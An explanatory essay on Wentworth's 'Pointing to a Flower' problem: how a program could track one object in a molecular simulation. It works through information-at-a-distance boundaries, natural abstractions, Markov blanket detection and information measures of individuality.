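# Pointing to a Flower: How an Agent Can Refer to an Object in the World, and Whether Reference Can Be Objective

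## The task of following one flower through a simulation

Reference is the relation between a word, thought or goal and the part of the world it is about. The name "Neptune" refers to one planet, and a gardener's plan to water the rose by the gate is about only that rose. Philosophers have long asked what makes this relation hold, and whether facts about the world determine which thing someone has in mind and where that thing ends, or whether people decide this by agreement. Anyone who wants to give a machine a goal about a particular object faces a practical version of the same question, because the machine must be able to pick out the object and track it as it changes.

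John Wentworth (2020) turned the question into a programming task in *Pointing to a Flower*. Wentworth works on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but the task can be stated without mentioning AI.

### The garden and its requirements

The task begins with a molecule-by-molecule simulation of a garden. The program stores the position and velocity of every particle and uses the forces between them to compute where each one goes next. It does not label any particles as part of a petal. A user may draw a boundary around one flower at time zero to show which object is meant, but the tracking code receives no further guidance. At any later time, it must return a bounding box (a box that just encloses the flower), a picture of the flower with the background removed, and a list of the particles in the flower at that time.

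Nobody could run this simulation, because a gram of water alone holds about 3 × 10²² molecules, and each needs at least six numbers for its position and velocity. But Wentworth asks how to write the code "even in principle", so we can ignore computing power and ask only what the code should look for.

The code has to follow the flower despite four difficulties. The flower moves, both through space and relative to its neighbours. It changes shape as it grows, blooms and wilts. Other flowers nearby may look just like it. It also keeps losing molecules. *Combination of long-term 13CO2 labeling and isotopolog profiling allows turnover analysis* reports median rates of protein breakdown in leaves of 0.08 a day in barley and 0.11 a day in Arabidopsis, a small cress that laboratories use as a model plant. At those rates, a leaf replaces half its copies of a typical protein in roughly six to nine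 days. Rates vary widely, and one Arabidopsis protein turns over at 1.93 a day, so half of it is replaced in under nine hours. Petals may well differ from leaves, but a flower that stays open for a couple of weeks is unlikely to finish with the same proteins it started with.

The code may return an error only if the flower has died and rotted away, leaving no distinguishable flower. A commenter on the post wanted it to also handle the case where "the flower is now two flowers", but said they had no suggestion for how.

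The code succeeds if it captures roughly the notion of "this flower" that a person would have. This standard is reasonable, but it is also a substantial assumption. A method could be mechanical and make no reference to people, yet still count as correct only because people agree with its output.

### Six definitions that fail

Wentworth goes through six quick answers and gives a problem or counterexample for each.

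The crudest rule defines the flower as the molecules that lay inside its boundary at time zero. This fails because the flower keeps exchanging molecules with its surroundings. After some weeks, most of the molecules on the list are scattered through the soil and the air, and a bounding box around them might cover most of the garden. One could instead define the flower as whatever now lies inside the original boundary. But if somebody moves the pot, the code returns only the air where the flower used to be.

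Defining the flower by its appearance works no better. If the flower is whatever resembles, in a rendered image, the thing that was inside the boundary at the start, we lose it when it blooms or wilts, and we also pick up any similar flower in the next bed. A related but more sophisticated method, clustering, sorts the data into groups of similar items and treats the flower as one instance of a recurring pattern. This fails if the garden contains no other flower, because there is then no recurring pattern to find. People, by contrast, can pick out and follow a weird object that resembles nothing they have ever seen.

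The fifth proposal is physical: the flower is the region of high density that connects, through space and time, with the region inside the first boundary. In air this looks promising, since petals are far denser than what surrounds them. Dunk the flower in a bucket of water and the contrast all but disappears, so the connected dense region now includes the water. (A flower on its stem arguably raises the same difficulty with no bucket at all, since the stem is dense too, and so is the soil.)

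The last proposal uses biology to define the flower as every membrane-bound compartment whose DNA roughly matches the DNA inside the original boundary, plus anything within a few microns of those membranes. Wentworth's counterexample is expansion microscopy, which enlarges a specimen so that an ordinary microscope can resolve finer detail. *Expanding boundaries* (Hümpfer, Thielhorn and Ewers, 2024) describes how the experimenter anchors labelled molecules from chemically preserved cells in a gel, then makes the gel swell so that the molecules move apart but keep their relative arrangement. *Super-resolution expansion microscopy in plant roots* reports that plant cell walls hold the tissue together and hinder the swelling unless the experimenter removes them. So the cells break open and the membranes that the definition relies on may be gone, but Wentworth says it is still the same flower.

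That verdict is debatable. The cells were dead before the swelling began, and some people would call the result a specimen of the flower rather than the flower. The definition also has more obvious faults, which Wentworth mentions in passing. It does not cover nonliving objects, and it cannot distinguish between clones. Two roses on one bush share their DNA, so the code would return both.

Updating the answer at every time step, by finding whatever best continues the flower of a moment ago, handles slow turnover and ordinary movement. The connected-region proposal already does this, but the bucket example shows that it still needs a rule for deciding which molecules at the edge belong to the flower at each step. Wentworth keeps the counterexamples as test cases for the post's own proposal, which places the flower's edge where little information crosses.

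### Recognising flowers and following this one

Software has recognised flowers in photographs for years, and one commenter called the garden task a fairly small extension of that work. The commenter suggested that training a neural network on whatever people consider to be a flower would nearly solve the problem.

But a recogniser identifies kinds of object, not individuals. Given two daisies, it correctly detects a daisy twice, but this doesn't show which one the user marked. If a gardener swaps two near-identical daisies overnight, the scene looks the same in the morning, so the recogniser gives the same output, even though the right answer to "where is the one from yesterday?" has changed. A reply in the thread makes this point and adds that the task supplies no training data beyond the single boundary at time zero. The reply also describes a case where the simulator switches from classical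 to quantum physics. Every variable in the data would be different, but there would still be a flower in the garden to follow.

The commenter partly answered this by pointing out that commercial face-identification systems are good enough to authorise payments without prior training on the particular face, and that movement trackers use history and continuity as well as looks, so twins do not confuse them. The commenter is right about what software can do, and programs that follow a marked object through a video have improved since. But a successful tracker does not answer Wentworth's question, because it returns a patch of an image and a person decides whether the patch is right. The garden task requires an account of what makes it right, down to particles that no camera sees.

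### Terms for the parts of the problem

The *referent* is the part of the world that a word, concept or goal is about, which here is the flower in the garden, from bud to compost. A *pointer* is whatever an agent or program uses to pick out the referent, which here is the boundary that the user draws at time zero. The two can differ. If a careless user draws a boundary that leaves out the tip of a petal, the referent is still the whole flower.

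A *carving* is a way of dividing the world into objects and kinds. One carving of the garden contains flowers, stems and soil, another treats each plant as a single object, and a botanist's might go down to cells. The simulation is a *low-level model*, which describes the world in its smallest parts and marks no objects in it. The gardener instead has a *world-model*, an internal description of the world that an agent uses to predict what it will observe. Hers contains things such as roses and frost, and she can predict the garden fairly well with it even though it has no list of molecules.

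A world-model contains *observables*, whose values the agent can read off directly, and *latent variables*, whose values it has to infer. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the distinction with a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects and a node stands for the agent's decision. Variables with an arrow straight into that node are observable for that decision, and the rest are latent. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on the agent and the moment. The paper's example is Neptune, which astronomers first inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet was latent for all of them until September 1846, when Johann Galle saw it through a telescope, which amounts to adding an arrow to the diagram. In the garden, the light that reaches the gardener's eye is observable, but the layout of the veins inside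 a petal is latent until she looks through a microscope.

Wentworth's code can observe the position of every molecule, since all the positions are in memory. The flower is a latent variable, because no entry in memory records whether a given molecule belongs to it. Galle's telescope made a latent variable observable by supplying new data, but the code already has all the data and lacks only a definition of the flower.

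### Information in bits

Several attempts at a definition rely on how much one part of the garden reveals about another, and information theory measures this in bits. Learning something gives one bit for each halving of the possibilities, weighted by probability, as *A visual introduction to information theory (2022)* explains. The *entropy* of a variable X, written H(X), is the average number of bits that a person gains by learning its value:

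H(X) = the sum over all values x of p(x) × log₂(1/p(x))

Ann flips a coin in one room while Ben waits in the next. If the coin is fair, each side has probability ½ and the entropy is 1 bit, so three flips give 3 bits. If the coin has heads on both sides, the flip gives Ben no information because he already knew the result. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations (2025)* works through the same cases.

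*Mutual information* measures how much one variable reveals about another. In the notation of *Towards a Unification of Logic and Information Theory (2023)* it is

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

where H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains, on average, once Y is known. Say that Ann flips the fair coin and calls out the result. If Ben always hears her correctly, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information between the flip and what he hears is 1 bit. If a noisy corridor makes him mishear one call in ten, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain and the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If the noise drowns her out altogether, it is zero.

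The flower works like the coin, but with far larger numbers. The pattern of veins in a petal today has high mutual information with the pattern in the same petal tomorrow, even though many of the molecules will have changed. It has almost none with the arrangement of molecules in a pond across the garden.

### Three senses of "objective"

Suppose a drop of dew sits on the petal. There may or may not be an objective answer to whether its molecules belong to the flower. "Objective" can mean several things here, and an answer can be objective in one sense but not in another.

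Philosophers of science would probably first take "objective" to mean *mind-independent*, or fixed by the world whatever any observer senses or wants. Howard Sankey, in *Realism and the Epistemic Objectivity of Science*, calls this the ontological notion and distinguishes it from objectivity about truth and about methods of justification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* illustrates the idea with a tree, which looks different as one walks towards it but does not itself change. It also describes the prospects of a science that describes the world from no perspective as "fairly slim", but that judgement is about science in general and does not settle the question about the dew. The flower's edge would be mind-independent if that question had a right answer even in a garden that no creature had ever seen.

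A carving can also be objective in the sense of being *convergent*, meaning that many different observers arrive at it. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) point out in *Natural Latents* that babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Babies must therefore do most of the work of finding candidate referents before they hear the word, and since they grow up to understand one another, they must find much the same candidates. But convergence does not show that a carving is independent of minds. People agree about the colour of a petal largely because they have similar eyes, and a bee, which sees ultraviolet, would see it differently.

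Finally, something may be objective because it is *translatable*, meaning that every adequate description can express it through a correct rule of translation. Two surveyors who measure from different corners of the garden write down different coordinates for the same flower, and subtraction turns one set into the other. Wentworth and Lorell ask the analogous question of when the latent variables in one agent's world-model, which represent its concepts, are a function of those in another's.

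The answer may differ from one sense to the next. For example, any adequate theory of physics can express "the part of the flower more than ten centimetres above the soil", so it is translatable, but hardly anyone would arrive at it unprompted.

An exchange under Wentworth's post shows why it helps to distinguish the senses of "objective". One commenter held that the problem has no objectively correct answer, because what counts as the flower depends on why someone is tracking it. The reply was that an algorithm can be correct even where the answer is ambiguous, as long as it returns several answers in the cases where people also hesitate, and that the examples in the thread so far mostly fitted this. A few examples from a comment thread are weak evidence, and even if the match held everywhere, it would show that the algorithm agrees with people, not that the answer is independent of minds,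 which is what the commenter denied.

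## An object as a boundary that little information crosses

Someone across the garden can see the flower's colour and outline but not the layout of its cells. Wentworth's own proposal in *Pointing to a Flower* starts from that difference. It tries to locate the flower's edge based on how much of what lies inside a boundary affects things far outside it.

### Inside, in between and far away

The proposal sorts the simulation's variables into three groups. X contains the variables inside the candidate object, Y contains the variables far away from it, and Z contains everything in between. In the garden, Z is mostly air. Its molecules collide so often and so irregularly that they destroy nearly every trace of what individual cells are doing, so only a little of the information in X ever reaches Y. The summary f(X) is the part that matters to Y. In symbols,

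P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

which means that someone who knows only f(X) can predict the far-away variables as well as someone who knows X in full. X itself would meet this condition, so we want the smallest summary that does.

Wentworth had already set out this definition in a slightly earlier post, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, with examples from astronomy and computing. An astronomer who wants to predict the sun's path can treat every other star as a point, because at that distance only the star's total mass and centre of mass matter. Someone who types "4+3" into a computer can ignore the exact voltages in the arithmetic circuit, because a few microns away the voltages matter only through the numbers they represent.

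In these examples we already know where the star or the circuit ends, but the garden code has no record of where the flower ends. Wentworth therefore uses the definition in reverse, comparing possible boundaries by the size of the summary they require. Each boundary is a region of spacetime, which determines what counts as the flower at every moment of the simulation. The user's drawing fixes the region at time zero and leaves it unconstrained afterward. The flower is the region for which f(X) is *locally minimal*, so that any small change to the later boundary would make the summary larger.

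The summary f(X) grows when the boundary doesn't follow the flower. If someone moves the pot and the boundary stays where it was, the flower at time zero is in X and the flower an hour later is in Y. Its cells have kept roughly the same layout, so X contains a detailed description of something far away, and f(X) has to include all of that description.

### A count with invented numbers

Suppose the flower's outer surface carries 20 bits that affect distant things, through how it reflects light and deflects wind and raindrops. Inside are 1,000 cells, each carrying one bit, such as whether the cell is large or small. Each bit is independent of all the others and lasts as long as the flower. A real flower would have far more, but the arithmetic is the same.

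A boundary that follows the flower keeps the cells inside, so f(X) holds only the 20 surface bits. If the boundary stays behind when the pot moves, anyone who knows the cells at time zero can predict the cells that are now far away, so f(X) must hold 1,020 bits. If the boundary follows the flower but at some point drops one cell, counting it as far away from then on, f(X) must hold 21 bits. Each further cell dropped adds another bit, so following the whole flower is a local minimum.

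The last figure depends on counting the dropped cell as far away. Wentworth mostly uses physical distance to decide what is far away, and a cell in the middle of a petal is close to the rest of the petal. If we count the cell as in between, the total stays at 20. It also stays at 20 if the boundary takes in an extra millimetre of air, because the air holds no lasting information. So the count is much worse for a boundary that loses the flower, but it depends little on exactly where the edge runs. We couldn't use it to decide whether a drop of dew belongs to the petal, for instance, since the molecules in the drop are as disordered as those in the air.

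### The earlier counterexamples

The proposal handles the cases that the six quick definitions failed on well. Molecular turnover isn't a problem, because the lasting information is in the layout of the cells, not in the particular molecules. Blooming and wilting change the surface, but much of the inner structure carries over from one day to the next. Once the flower has rotted, later events are roughly independent of it, so the boundary can end and the code can return its error.

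If a gardener swaps two near-identical daisies overnight, each keeps its own layout of cells, so a boundary that ends up around the wrong daisy needs a much larger summary. The same is true of two roses on one bush. f(X) has to include their shared genome, because anyone could learn it from the other rose, but this adds the same amount whether or not the boundary follows the right rose. A garden with only one flower is no harder, because the method never compares the flower with others.

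The boundary also works for a flower in a bucket of water, because the water molecules around the petals wipe out fine detail at least as well as air does. Expansion microscopy swells the flower but preserves its layout, so the boundary still picks out the flower in the gel, as Wentworth wants. Wentworth generalizes from such cases that a process that maintains an object's low-level structure generally maintains the object, while one that destroys most of that structure destroys the object. By that rule, a flower pressed in a book has probably survived, but one put in a blender has not.

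### A garden without uncertainty

Bits measure uncertainty. If the simulation is deterministic and the program knows its exact starting state, every variable and every summary has zero entropy. Counting bits then can't distinguish one boundary from another. Uncertainty could come from quantum noise, random starting conditions or an observer who doesn't know the details. Wentworth calls the observer the "obvious" answer but is not satisfied with it, because a superintelligence that knew the position of every molecule should still be able to use the concept of a flower.

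The alternative is to use causes instead of probabilities, and ask what would happen to Y if someone reached into the simulation and changed X. If they alter a cell at time zero, the same cell will be different an hour later. For a boundary that stayed behind, this is a change in something far away, so f(X) must record it, but for a boundary that followed the flower, nothing far away changes. This gives 1,020 and 20 again. More formally, *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* requires that any two interventions on X that give the same f(X) have the same effects on Y, even if someone also intervenes on other parts of Y. A driver planning a trip from San Francisco to Los Angeles relies on this when they decide only to reach the highway by noon and to choose the streets later.

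Chaos makes this reply less convincing. In a deterministic garden, altering one cell would slightly disturb the air around it, and the disturbance would grow until it had moved molecules everywhere, so strictly speaking Y depends on every detail of X. Wentworth answers that chaos makes the effects of such interventions look like noise, but admits that this answer is "very hand-wavy". The effects would not look like noise to the superintelligence, because it can calculate every collision.

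When Daniel Filan questioned him about this in AXRP's *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, a 2022 podcast interview, Wentworth appealed to the limits of measurement. On a billiard table, each collision roughly doubles the error in a ball's angle. If an error in position doubled in the same way, a nanometre would become more than a centimetre after 24 collisions. Nobody can measure the balls precisely enough to compensate for this growth, and nobody could store the state of the whole universe in the atoms of one body. This explains well why people need summaries, but it again relies on an ignorant observer, which Wentworth had wanted to avoid.

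### Leaks and contorted boundaries

Physicists could probably map the inside of a flower from three metres away, perhaps with microwaves. So information about the cells may be leaving the flower all the time, and it seems that f(X) should include it. Wentworth replies that X, Y and Z are sets of variables and need not be places, so we can assign the microwaves to Z however far they travel. Noise soon destroys the information they carry unless they reach an instrument built to detect them. A useful world-model also contains many objects, and the variables that count as far away are the ones inside the other objects, so a leak matters only if it carries information from one object to another.

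But suppose a botanist scans the flower and saves the bit for each of its 1,000 cells on a laptop. The laptop is another object, so a boundary that follows the flower now needs 1,020 bits. A boundary that stays behind when the pot moves also needs 1,020, as does one that drops a cell along the way, because the laptop already holds that cell's bit. The minimum has disappeared, even though the scan didn't change the flower or make it harder for anyone to follow. We could restore the minimum by assigning the laptop to Z, but then somebody has to decide which records to ignore. A commenter on *Abstraction = Information at a Distance* raised a similar worry about "row hammer", an attack on computer memory in which the details of electrical charge, which programmers normally ignore, start to matter.

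"The size of f(X)" is also ambiguous when leaks are faint. If Ben mishears one coin flip in ten, the flip and what he hears share only about 0.53 bits, but a full summary of the flip for predicting what he hears still has to include whether it was heads or tails, which takes 1 bit. Wentworth doesn't say whether to minimise the shared information or the size of the summary. If it is the size of the summary, a cell with any influence on the far side of the garden, however weak, adds a full bit.

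A strange enough boundary could also need fewer bits than the flower's. Suppose five of the surface bits reach the rest of the garden only through light from one petal. A boundary that included this light and everything it touched would keep those five bits inside and need only 15. Wentworth's solution is to add the complexity of the boundary to the information in f(X). Describing all the paths the light takes would require far more than the five bits saved.

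But the penalty has to be the right size. A flower's outline is complicated and moves, so it is harder to describe than a stationary boundary. In the example, keeping the boundary still adds 1,000 bits to f(X), so the stationary boundary scores better if the flower's movements take more than 1,000 bits to describe. A real flower has far more inner structure, which favors a boundary that moves with it. But the post gives no measure of complexity, so nobody can check whether this is enough.

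### Using structure that nobody has seen

People followed flowers for thousands of years before they had microscopes, so they can't have relied on knowing where the cells were. Wentworth replies that they only needed to believe that a flower has *some* inner structure and that this structure lasts. A gardener who has never looked at the veins in a petal can still expect them to branch today much as they did yesterday. In the same way, before Ben hears how a fair coin landed, he knows that the result carries one bit of information.

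Wentworth thinks our limited knowledge of flowers even supports the proposal. By definition, f(X) contains everything that anyone could learn about X by looking only at Y. For a flower, this is whatever we can find out without cutting it open or examining it up close. We usually don't examine flowers that closely, so we should expect our concept of a flower to consist of roughly this information.

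One commenter remained sceptical because they thought people recognise objects as recurring patterns and combinations of patterns, which is how we would recognise a rubber wine glass the first time we saw one. They thought a totally different method was unlikely to give the same answers unless it was "sneaking human intuition" in somewhere. Wentworth answered that we use patterns to infer an object's lasting structure, and that the proposal is to look for that structure directly. Both agreed that words such as "grammar", "running" and "cold" have recurring patterns but no such structure behind them. So at best the proposal accounts for physical objects, and most words need a different account.

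### Petals, half-flowers and a cubic metre of air

Another commenter asked how the program could know that the user was pointing at the flower and not at one of its petals. Wentworth agreed that a petal is an object too, and expected a boundary that follows one petal to be a local minimum. The drawing at time zero rules out the petal boundary because it goes around the whole flower.

The same commenter pointed out that people can refer to "this cubic meter of air". Wentworth replied that this is not an object, because there is no natural answer to where it is five minutes later. It might be the same cube of space, the same molecules, or a cube that has drifted with the wind. The bit count supports his reply, since air has almost no lasting inner structure and so none of the three boundaries is much better than the others by that measure.

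Wentworth also says that we can refer to the north half of a flower, but that no locally minimal boundary picks it out. The invented numbers don't support this as they stand. If each half has 500 cells and 10 of the surface bits, and each counts as far away from the other, then a boundary that follows the north half needs 10 bits, because the cells are independent and the north half carries no information about the south half. Dropping one of its cells later would add a bit, as before, so on these assumptions half a flower qualifies as an object as well as a whole one does.

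Now suppose the halves share 200 bits, because 200 cells in the north each match a cell in the south. A boundary around the north half needs 210 bits, since the matching cells are far away. Extending the boundary to include one of them from time zero onwards lowers the total by one bit. Once the boundary includes the whole southern half, including its surface, the total is back to 20 bits. The whole flower is therefore a minimum, and the north half no longer is.

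Whether half a flower counts as an object depends on how much the flower's two halves have in common. They surely have a lot in common, since they grew together and share veins. But the flower also has a lot in common with its stem. Wentworth's conclusion requires the connection to be strong within the flower and weak across its edge, which may be true but which nobody has measured.

What counts as an object also depends on which far-away things we care about. Wentworth says that no culture has a word for the north half of a flower, but that one might if that half got more sun and so revealed something useful about the rest of the world. He concedes that choosing the far-away things involves "subjectivity", but denies that just any boundary could be an object.

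The seat of a one-piece plastic chair is probably not an object by this test. Wentworth tentatively suggests that we follow the chair, which is an object, and locate the seat relative to it. If the chair changed shape drastically, there might no longer be an answer to which part was the seat. This seems right about how we follow a seat, but it doesn't explain why we mark off that part of the plastic.

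A flower minus one particular cell was meant as a counterexample of the opposite kind, a local minimum that no human would recognise as an object. Wentworth accepted it as an object. It is a weird one, but someone shown a drawing of it would understand what it meant to find it again later. The trouble is that with 1,000 independent cells there are about 10³⁰¹ ways to leave some out from the start, and the count penalises none of them. Philosophers call a closely related difficulty the problem of the many.

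The commenter thought the boundary people draw is a "fuzzy fiction" that they fill in only when they look closer. We might include a doubtful cell if it goes on to replicate and leave it out if it soon dies. Wentworth thought the boundary in such a case is sharp and we just don't yet have the information to say where it is.

### When there is more than one answer

Other commenters raised the ship of Theseus, an old puzzle about a ship whose owners replace its planks one at a time, along with a harder version in which somebody builds a second ship from the old planks. One of them took the proposal to imply that gradual replacement leaves the same ship. Wentworth said the harder version has several admissible boundaries. The wood carries its inner structure over to the second ship, but the nails and the order of the boards may differ. Which ship we follow depends on whether the things affected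 by those connections count as nearby or far away. If the builders reproduced the original down to the last molecule, all the information would carry over and the algorithm would "unambiguously say it's the same ship".

Wentworth gave the same answer for a bacterium that divides. There are several locally minimal boundaries, just as people see several reasonable answers. The simple count gives a different result if both daughter cells inherit the parent's inner structure. A boundary that follows only one of them leaves a copy of that structure far away, and f(X) has to include it. With a boundary around both, f(X) has to include much less information. Following one daughter becomes a minimum only if we treat the other as nearby, so the several answers come from different choices of Y, not from a single calculation.

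The commenter who denied that the garden task has an objectively correct answer wanted the program to return "N/A" in such cases, whereas Wentworth would have it return every admissible boundary. Wentworth's standard for a correct algorithm is that its answer should be ambiguous where people hesitate. The dividing bacterium and the rebuilt ship fit this standard reasonably well. The flower minus a cell does not, because the algorithm would find an enormous number of candidates, while a person asked to point to the flower wouldn't hesitate.

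### Correcting a careless drawing

Wentworth concludes that if random chunks of space are not objects, the user's drawing only has to be "good enough", because the code can refine it by moving to the closest local minimum of f(X). Suppose the drawing leaves out the tip of a petal. The veins continue into the tip, so the part inside the drawing carries a lot of information about the part outside. As the code extends the boundary over the tip, f(X) shrinks until the boundary reaches the real edge.

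This changes the original rule, which kept the drawing fixed at time zero. It also conflicts with what Wentworth says about the missing cell. If a flower minus one cell is an object, then a drawing that happens to miss a cell is already at a local minimum, and the code would not correct it. The method can fix the petal tip only if the tip shares enough information with the rest of the flower that leaving it out is not a minimum. That seems plausible for a petal tip and doubtful for a single cell. The correction stops working somewhere between the two, and the post doesn't specify where. If the user's line runs halfway between a petal and the whole flower, "closest" also needs a definition before the code can choose.

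### The wave test and later versions

Wentworth says the proposal is "formalizable" but not yet formalised. To turn it into code, someone would have to decide how to measure f(X) and the complexity of a boundary, how to weigh the two against each other, which variables count as far away, and which changes to a boundary count as small.

Wentworth suggested testing the idea on a wave, which can be simulated with a reasonable amount of computing power. The particles in a wave constantly change as the wave moves. The wave may change shape when it meets an obstacle, and there may or may not be similar waves nearby. Nobody appears to have published results from this test. The commenter who asked about petals thought a wave would be a good test in many ways, but too clean an example to show whether the program can tell a whole from its parts.

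Another reason to doubt that success with a wave would carry over to flowers, or the reverse, is that the argument about the flower relied on hidden structure, and a wave has little structure apart from its shape. If we take the 1,000 cell bits out of the example, following the flower and staying behind both need 20 bits, so there is no longer a minimum. The same would happen with a wave if the simulation included light, because distant observers could see its whole shape. In a simulation of water alone, the shape might stay hidden enough for the method to work.

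*Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's 2021 report on six months of work, explains why simulations of this kind were difficult. Computing which information reaches distant variables means averaging over all the noise in between. This problem is #P-complete in general, which means that no efficient method for solving it is known. Even writing down the result takes too much space, since ten patches of wood with ten possible states each have ten billion joint states. Wentworth had hoped to extend a method that worked for linear systems, where effects are proportional to causes, by treating small regions of more complicated systems as roughly linear. But chaos depends on how a system behaves over large regions, so a small region doesn't show which information will be lost.

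The slides for Topos Institute's *Abstraction = Information at a Distance*, a talk with the same title as the earlier post, give computed values for how strongly distant groups of variables vary together, split into independent components. The largest component is about 598,000, the next is 121 and the third is 0.19, so one or two quantities account for nearly all of the connection. This is evidence that f(X) can be very small, but the formula on the slides takes the groups of variables as given, while the garden task requires finding them.

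Much of the later theory has the same limitation. Under the "Telephone Theorem", the main result of the 2021 report, information passing through layer after layer of variables is either perfectly conserved or completely lost in the long run. Each layer is a Markov blanket, meaning that the inside affects the outside only through it. The theorem makes precise the idea that Z wipes out most of X, but someone still has to choose the layers. *Abstractions as Redundant Information* redefines the summary as information that appears in many places, as a gear's rotation speed does in every patch of its metal, and argues that this is equivalent to information at a distance. *Natural Abstractions* (Chan, Lang and Jenner, 2023) gives formal proofs of several of Wentworth's theorems and criticises the research programme's progress.

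The redundancy version suggests another way to find objects, by looking for a region whose parts all share some information. On AXRP, Wentworth applied this to a house with an antenna that beams out an episode of *The Simpsons*. Only a cone of air leading away from the house contains the episode, so there is a natural abstraction localised to that cone. If that makes the cone an object, it is a much odder one than a flower, and odder than the cubic metre of air that Wentworth had rejected.

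*Towards a Less Bullshit Model of Semantics* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) sketches the closest thing to a formal account of a single object. It describes a rigid teacup by a "geometry", the positions of its particles relative to one another, and a "trajectory", the path of one reference particle. The geometry can be worked out from the cup's state at any moment. If the cup moves around randomly for long enough, the geometry is also the only information about its early state that is still relevant much later. These two properties make the geometry approximately a natural latent.

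However, the sketch begins with only the particles of one teacup, and those particles never leave, so it assumes what the garden code has to find. Wentworth and Lorell admit that with several rigid objects in the same simulation, their definition would give one geometry for all of them together, and that they have proved nothing in this part of the post. In August 2024, in *… Wait, our models of semantics should inform fluid mechanics?!?*, Wentworth said that the approach should extend to eddies in a fluid, with adjustments because eddies are not rigid. An eddy is a good substitute for the proposed wave because it also keeps moving while the fluid passes through it, but the post presents this extension as a goal for the theory and reports no simulation.

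## Other methods of finding objects, and how they perform

Nobody has yet run Wentworth's boundary proposal on a garden, a wave or an eddy. Researchers in statistics, biology, developmental psychology and computer vision have also worked on how to tell which parts of some data are objects. Some of their methods can be run, but each of these fails part of the garden task.

### Markov blankets

A Markov blanket is a set of variables that screens the inside of something from everything outside it. If z stands for the inside, b for the blanket and s for the rest of the world, then b is a blanket when

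p(s, z | b) = p(s | b) × p(z | b)

Someone who knows b therefore learns nothing more about the inside by looking at the outside, or about the outside by looking at the inside. For example, if a gardener knows how the temperature of a sealed seed tin's wall has varied all day, she learns nothing more about the temperature inside by checking the weather.

The free energy principle, a theory that Karl Friston developed to describe anything that persists, defines a "thing" as whatever has a blanket. This definition is far too broad on its own. Beck and Ramstead (2025), in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, point out that every element of a system has a blanket at every moment, made up of its neighbours just before, during and after that moment. Much of the literature therefore added the requirement that a thing's elements stay the same over time. This excludes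 flames and flowers, but still counts any arbitrary stretch of a fuse as a thing.

Beck and Ramstead drop this requirement and let the membership change. Their program takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as inside, boundary or environment. Each of these three groups has a few large-scale variables, which have to account for the measurements of the elements currently in that group. The inside and the environment can influence each other only through the boundary, and an element must become boundary before it can pass from one to the other. The program alternates between estimating the most likely labels and estimating the large-scale variables, and it re-estimates the rules that connect them as it goes. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each system and kept the run with the best score, which rewards fit to the data and penalises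 complexity.

The clearest test of turnover was a burning fuse. The program received the fuel, oxidizer and temperature at 200 points along the fuse, for 200 simulated flames. The best-scoring solution labelled the burning stretch as the object, its front and back edges as the boundary, and the burned and unburned fuse as environment. The label followed the flame as it travelled, even though the fuel in the flame changed completely. When a flame went out, the program stopped labelling an object, as the garden code should once the flower has rotted. Some runs labelled the burned part behind the flame as the object, but these scored worse.

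A flame is a travelling wave, so this is close to the test Wentworth suggested. The bit count from the last section would probably fail here, because a flame has little lasting inner structure. Beck and Ramstead's program finds the flame because treating it as one thing makes the whole fuse simpler to describe.

The other tests are less encouraging for following an individual object. In Newton's cradle, the desk toy with a row of hanging balls, the most common solution gives the object label to whichever balls are moving, so the label passes from the ball on the left to the ball on the right while the balls stay in order. On the Lorenz attractor, a chaotic system in which a single point circles one region and then another, the "object" is the point while it is in the left-hand region. In a simulated cell, where a soup of particles forms a membrane around a nucleus, the program found five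 objects: the soup, the simple membrane, the same membrane after it had grown rotating arms, the loose nucleus and the tight nucleus. Since the membrane got a new label when its form changed, a flower bud might well get one when it opens.

Beck and Ramstead judge these results mainly by whether the labels look sensible. They also say that this version is unreliable for prediction, partly because it assumes effects are proportional to causes, and partly because the labels soon drift towards pure guesswork when no data come in.

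### Whether a blanket is part of the world

*The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between using Markov blankets to model a system and claiming that the system itself contains them, and warns against moving from the first to the second. The warning is persuasive because conditional independence holds between the variables of a model, and somebody has to choose those variables. In the same flower bed, a gardener whose model has one variable for each plant will find different blankets from a botanist whose model has one for each cell.

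The paper appeared with commentaries. In *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022) accept that the distinction is helpful but think it is too sharp, because interpretations run along a continuum from purely instrumental to ontological. Kiefer and Hohwy challenge the criticism from a realist position in *Bayesian realism and structural representation*. Friston's reply, *Maps and territories, smoke, and mirrors* (2022), discusses whether any one blanket is privileged. *The emperor has no blanket!* (2022) argues that the critics didn't go far enough, and that the blankets in Friston's theory don't do what its supporters claim even if we accept them.

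Beck and Ramstead's answer is the most useful for the garden because it includes a rule for selecting, from all the blankets, the one that gives the most compact description of the whole system. They add that this gives the labelled objects no "metaphysical significance", only usefulness for prediction and compression. They thus concede most of what Bruineberg and colleagues wanted. The fuse does show that blankets can describe things that move and exchange matter, which other critics had doubted. But the program selected its blanket by modelling the measurements it received, so different measurements might have led to a different blanket.

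### Scoring a thing by how well it predicts itself

A method from theoretical biology asks how much a candidate's present state reveals about its own next state. Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2020), in *The information theory of individuality*, wanted a procedure that visitors to another planet could use to find living things without knowing what to expect. It takes measurements over time and divides the variables into a system S and an environment E. With S′ for the system's next state, it computes three quantities:

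- organismal individuality, I(S′; S), which is how well the system alone predicts its next state
- colonial individuality, I(S′; S | E), which is what the system adds for someone who already knows the environment
- environmental determination, I(S′; E | S), which is what the environment adds for someone who already knows the system

Suppose the system is a switch that starts on or off with equal probability, and the environment is a fair coin that Ann flips every second. If the switch stays where it is, its current position perfectly predicts its next one, and its organismal score is 1 bit. If it copies the coin, the organismal score is zero and the whole bit comes from the environment. If it changes position whenever the coin lands heads, its next position is fully predictable from its current position and the coin together, but not at all from either alone, so the organismal score is zero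 and the colonial score is 1 bit.

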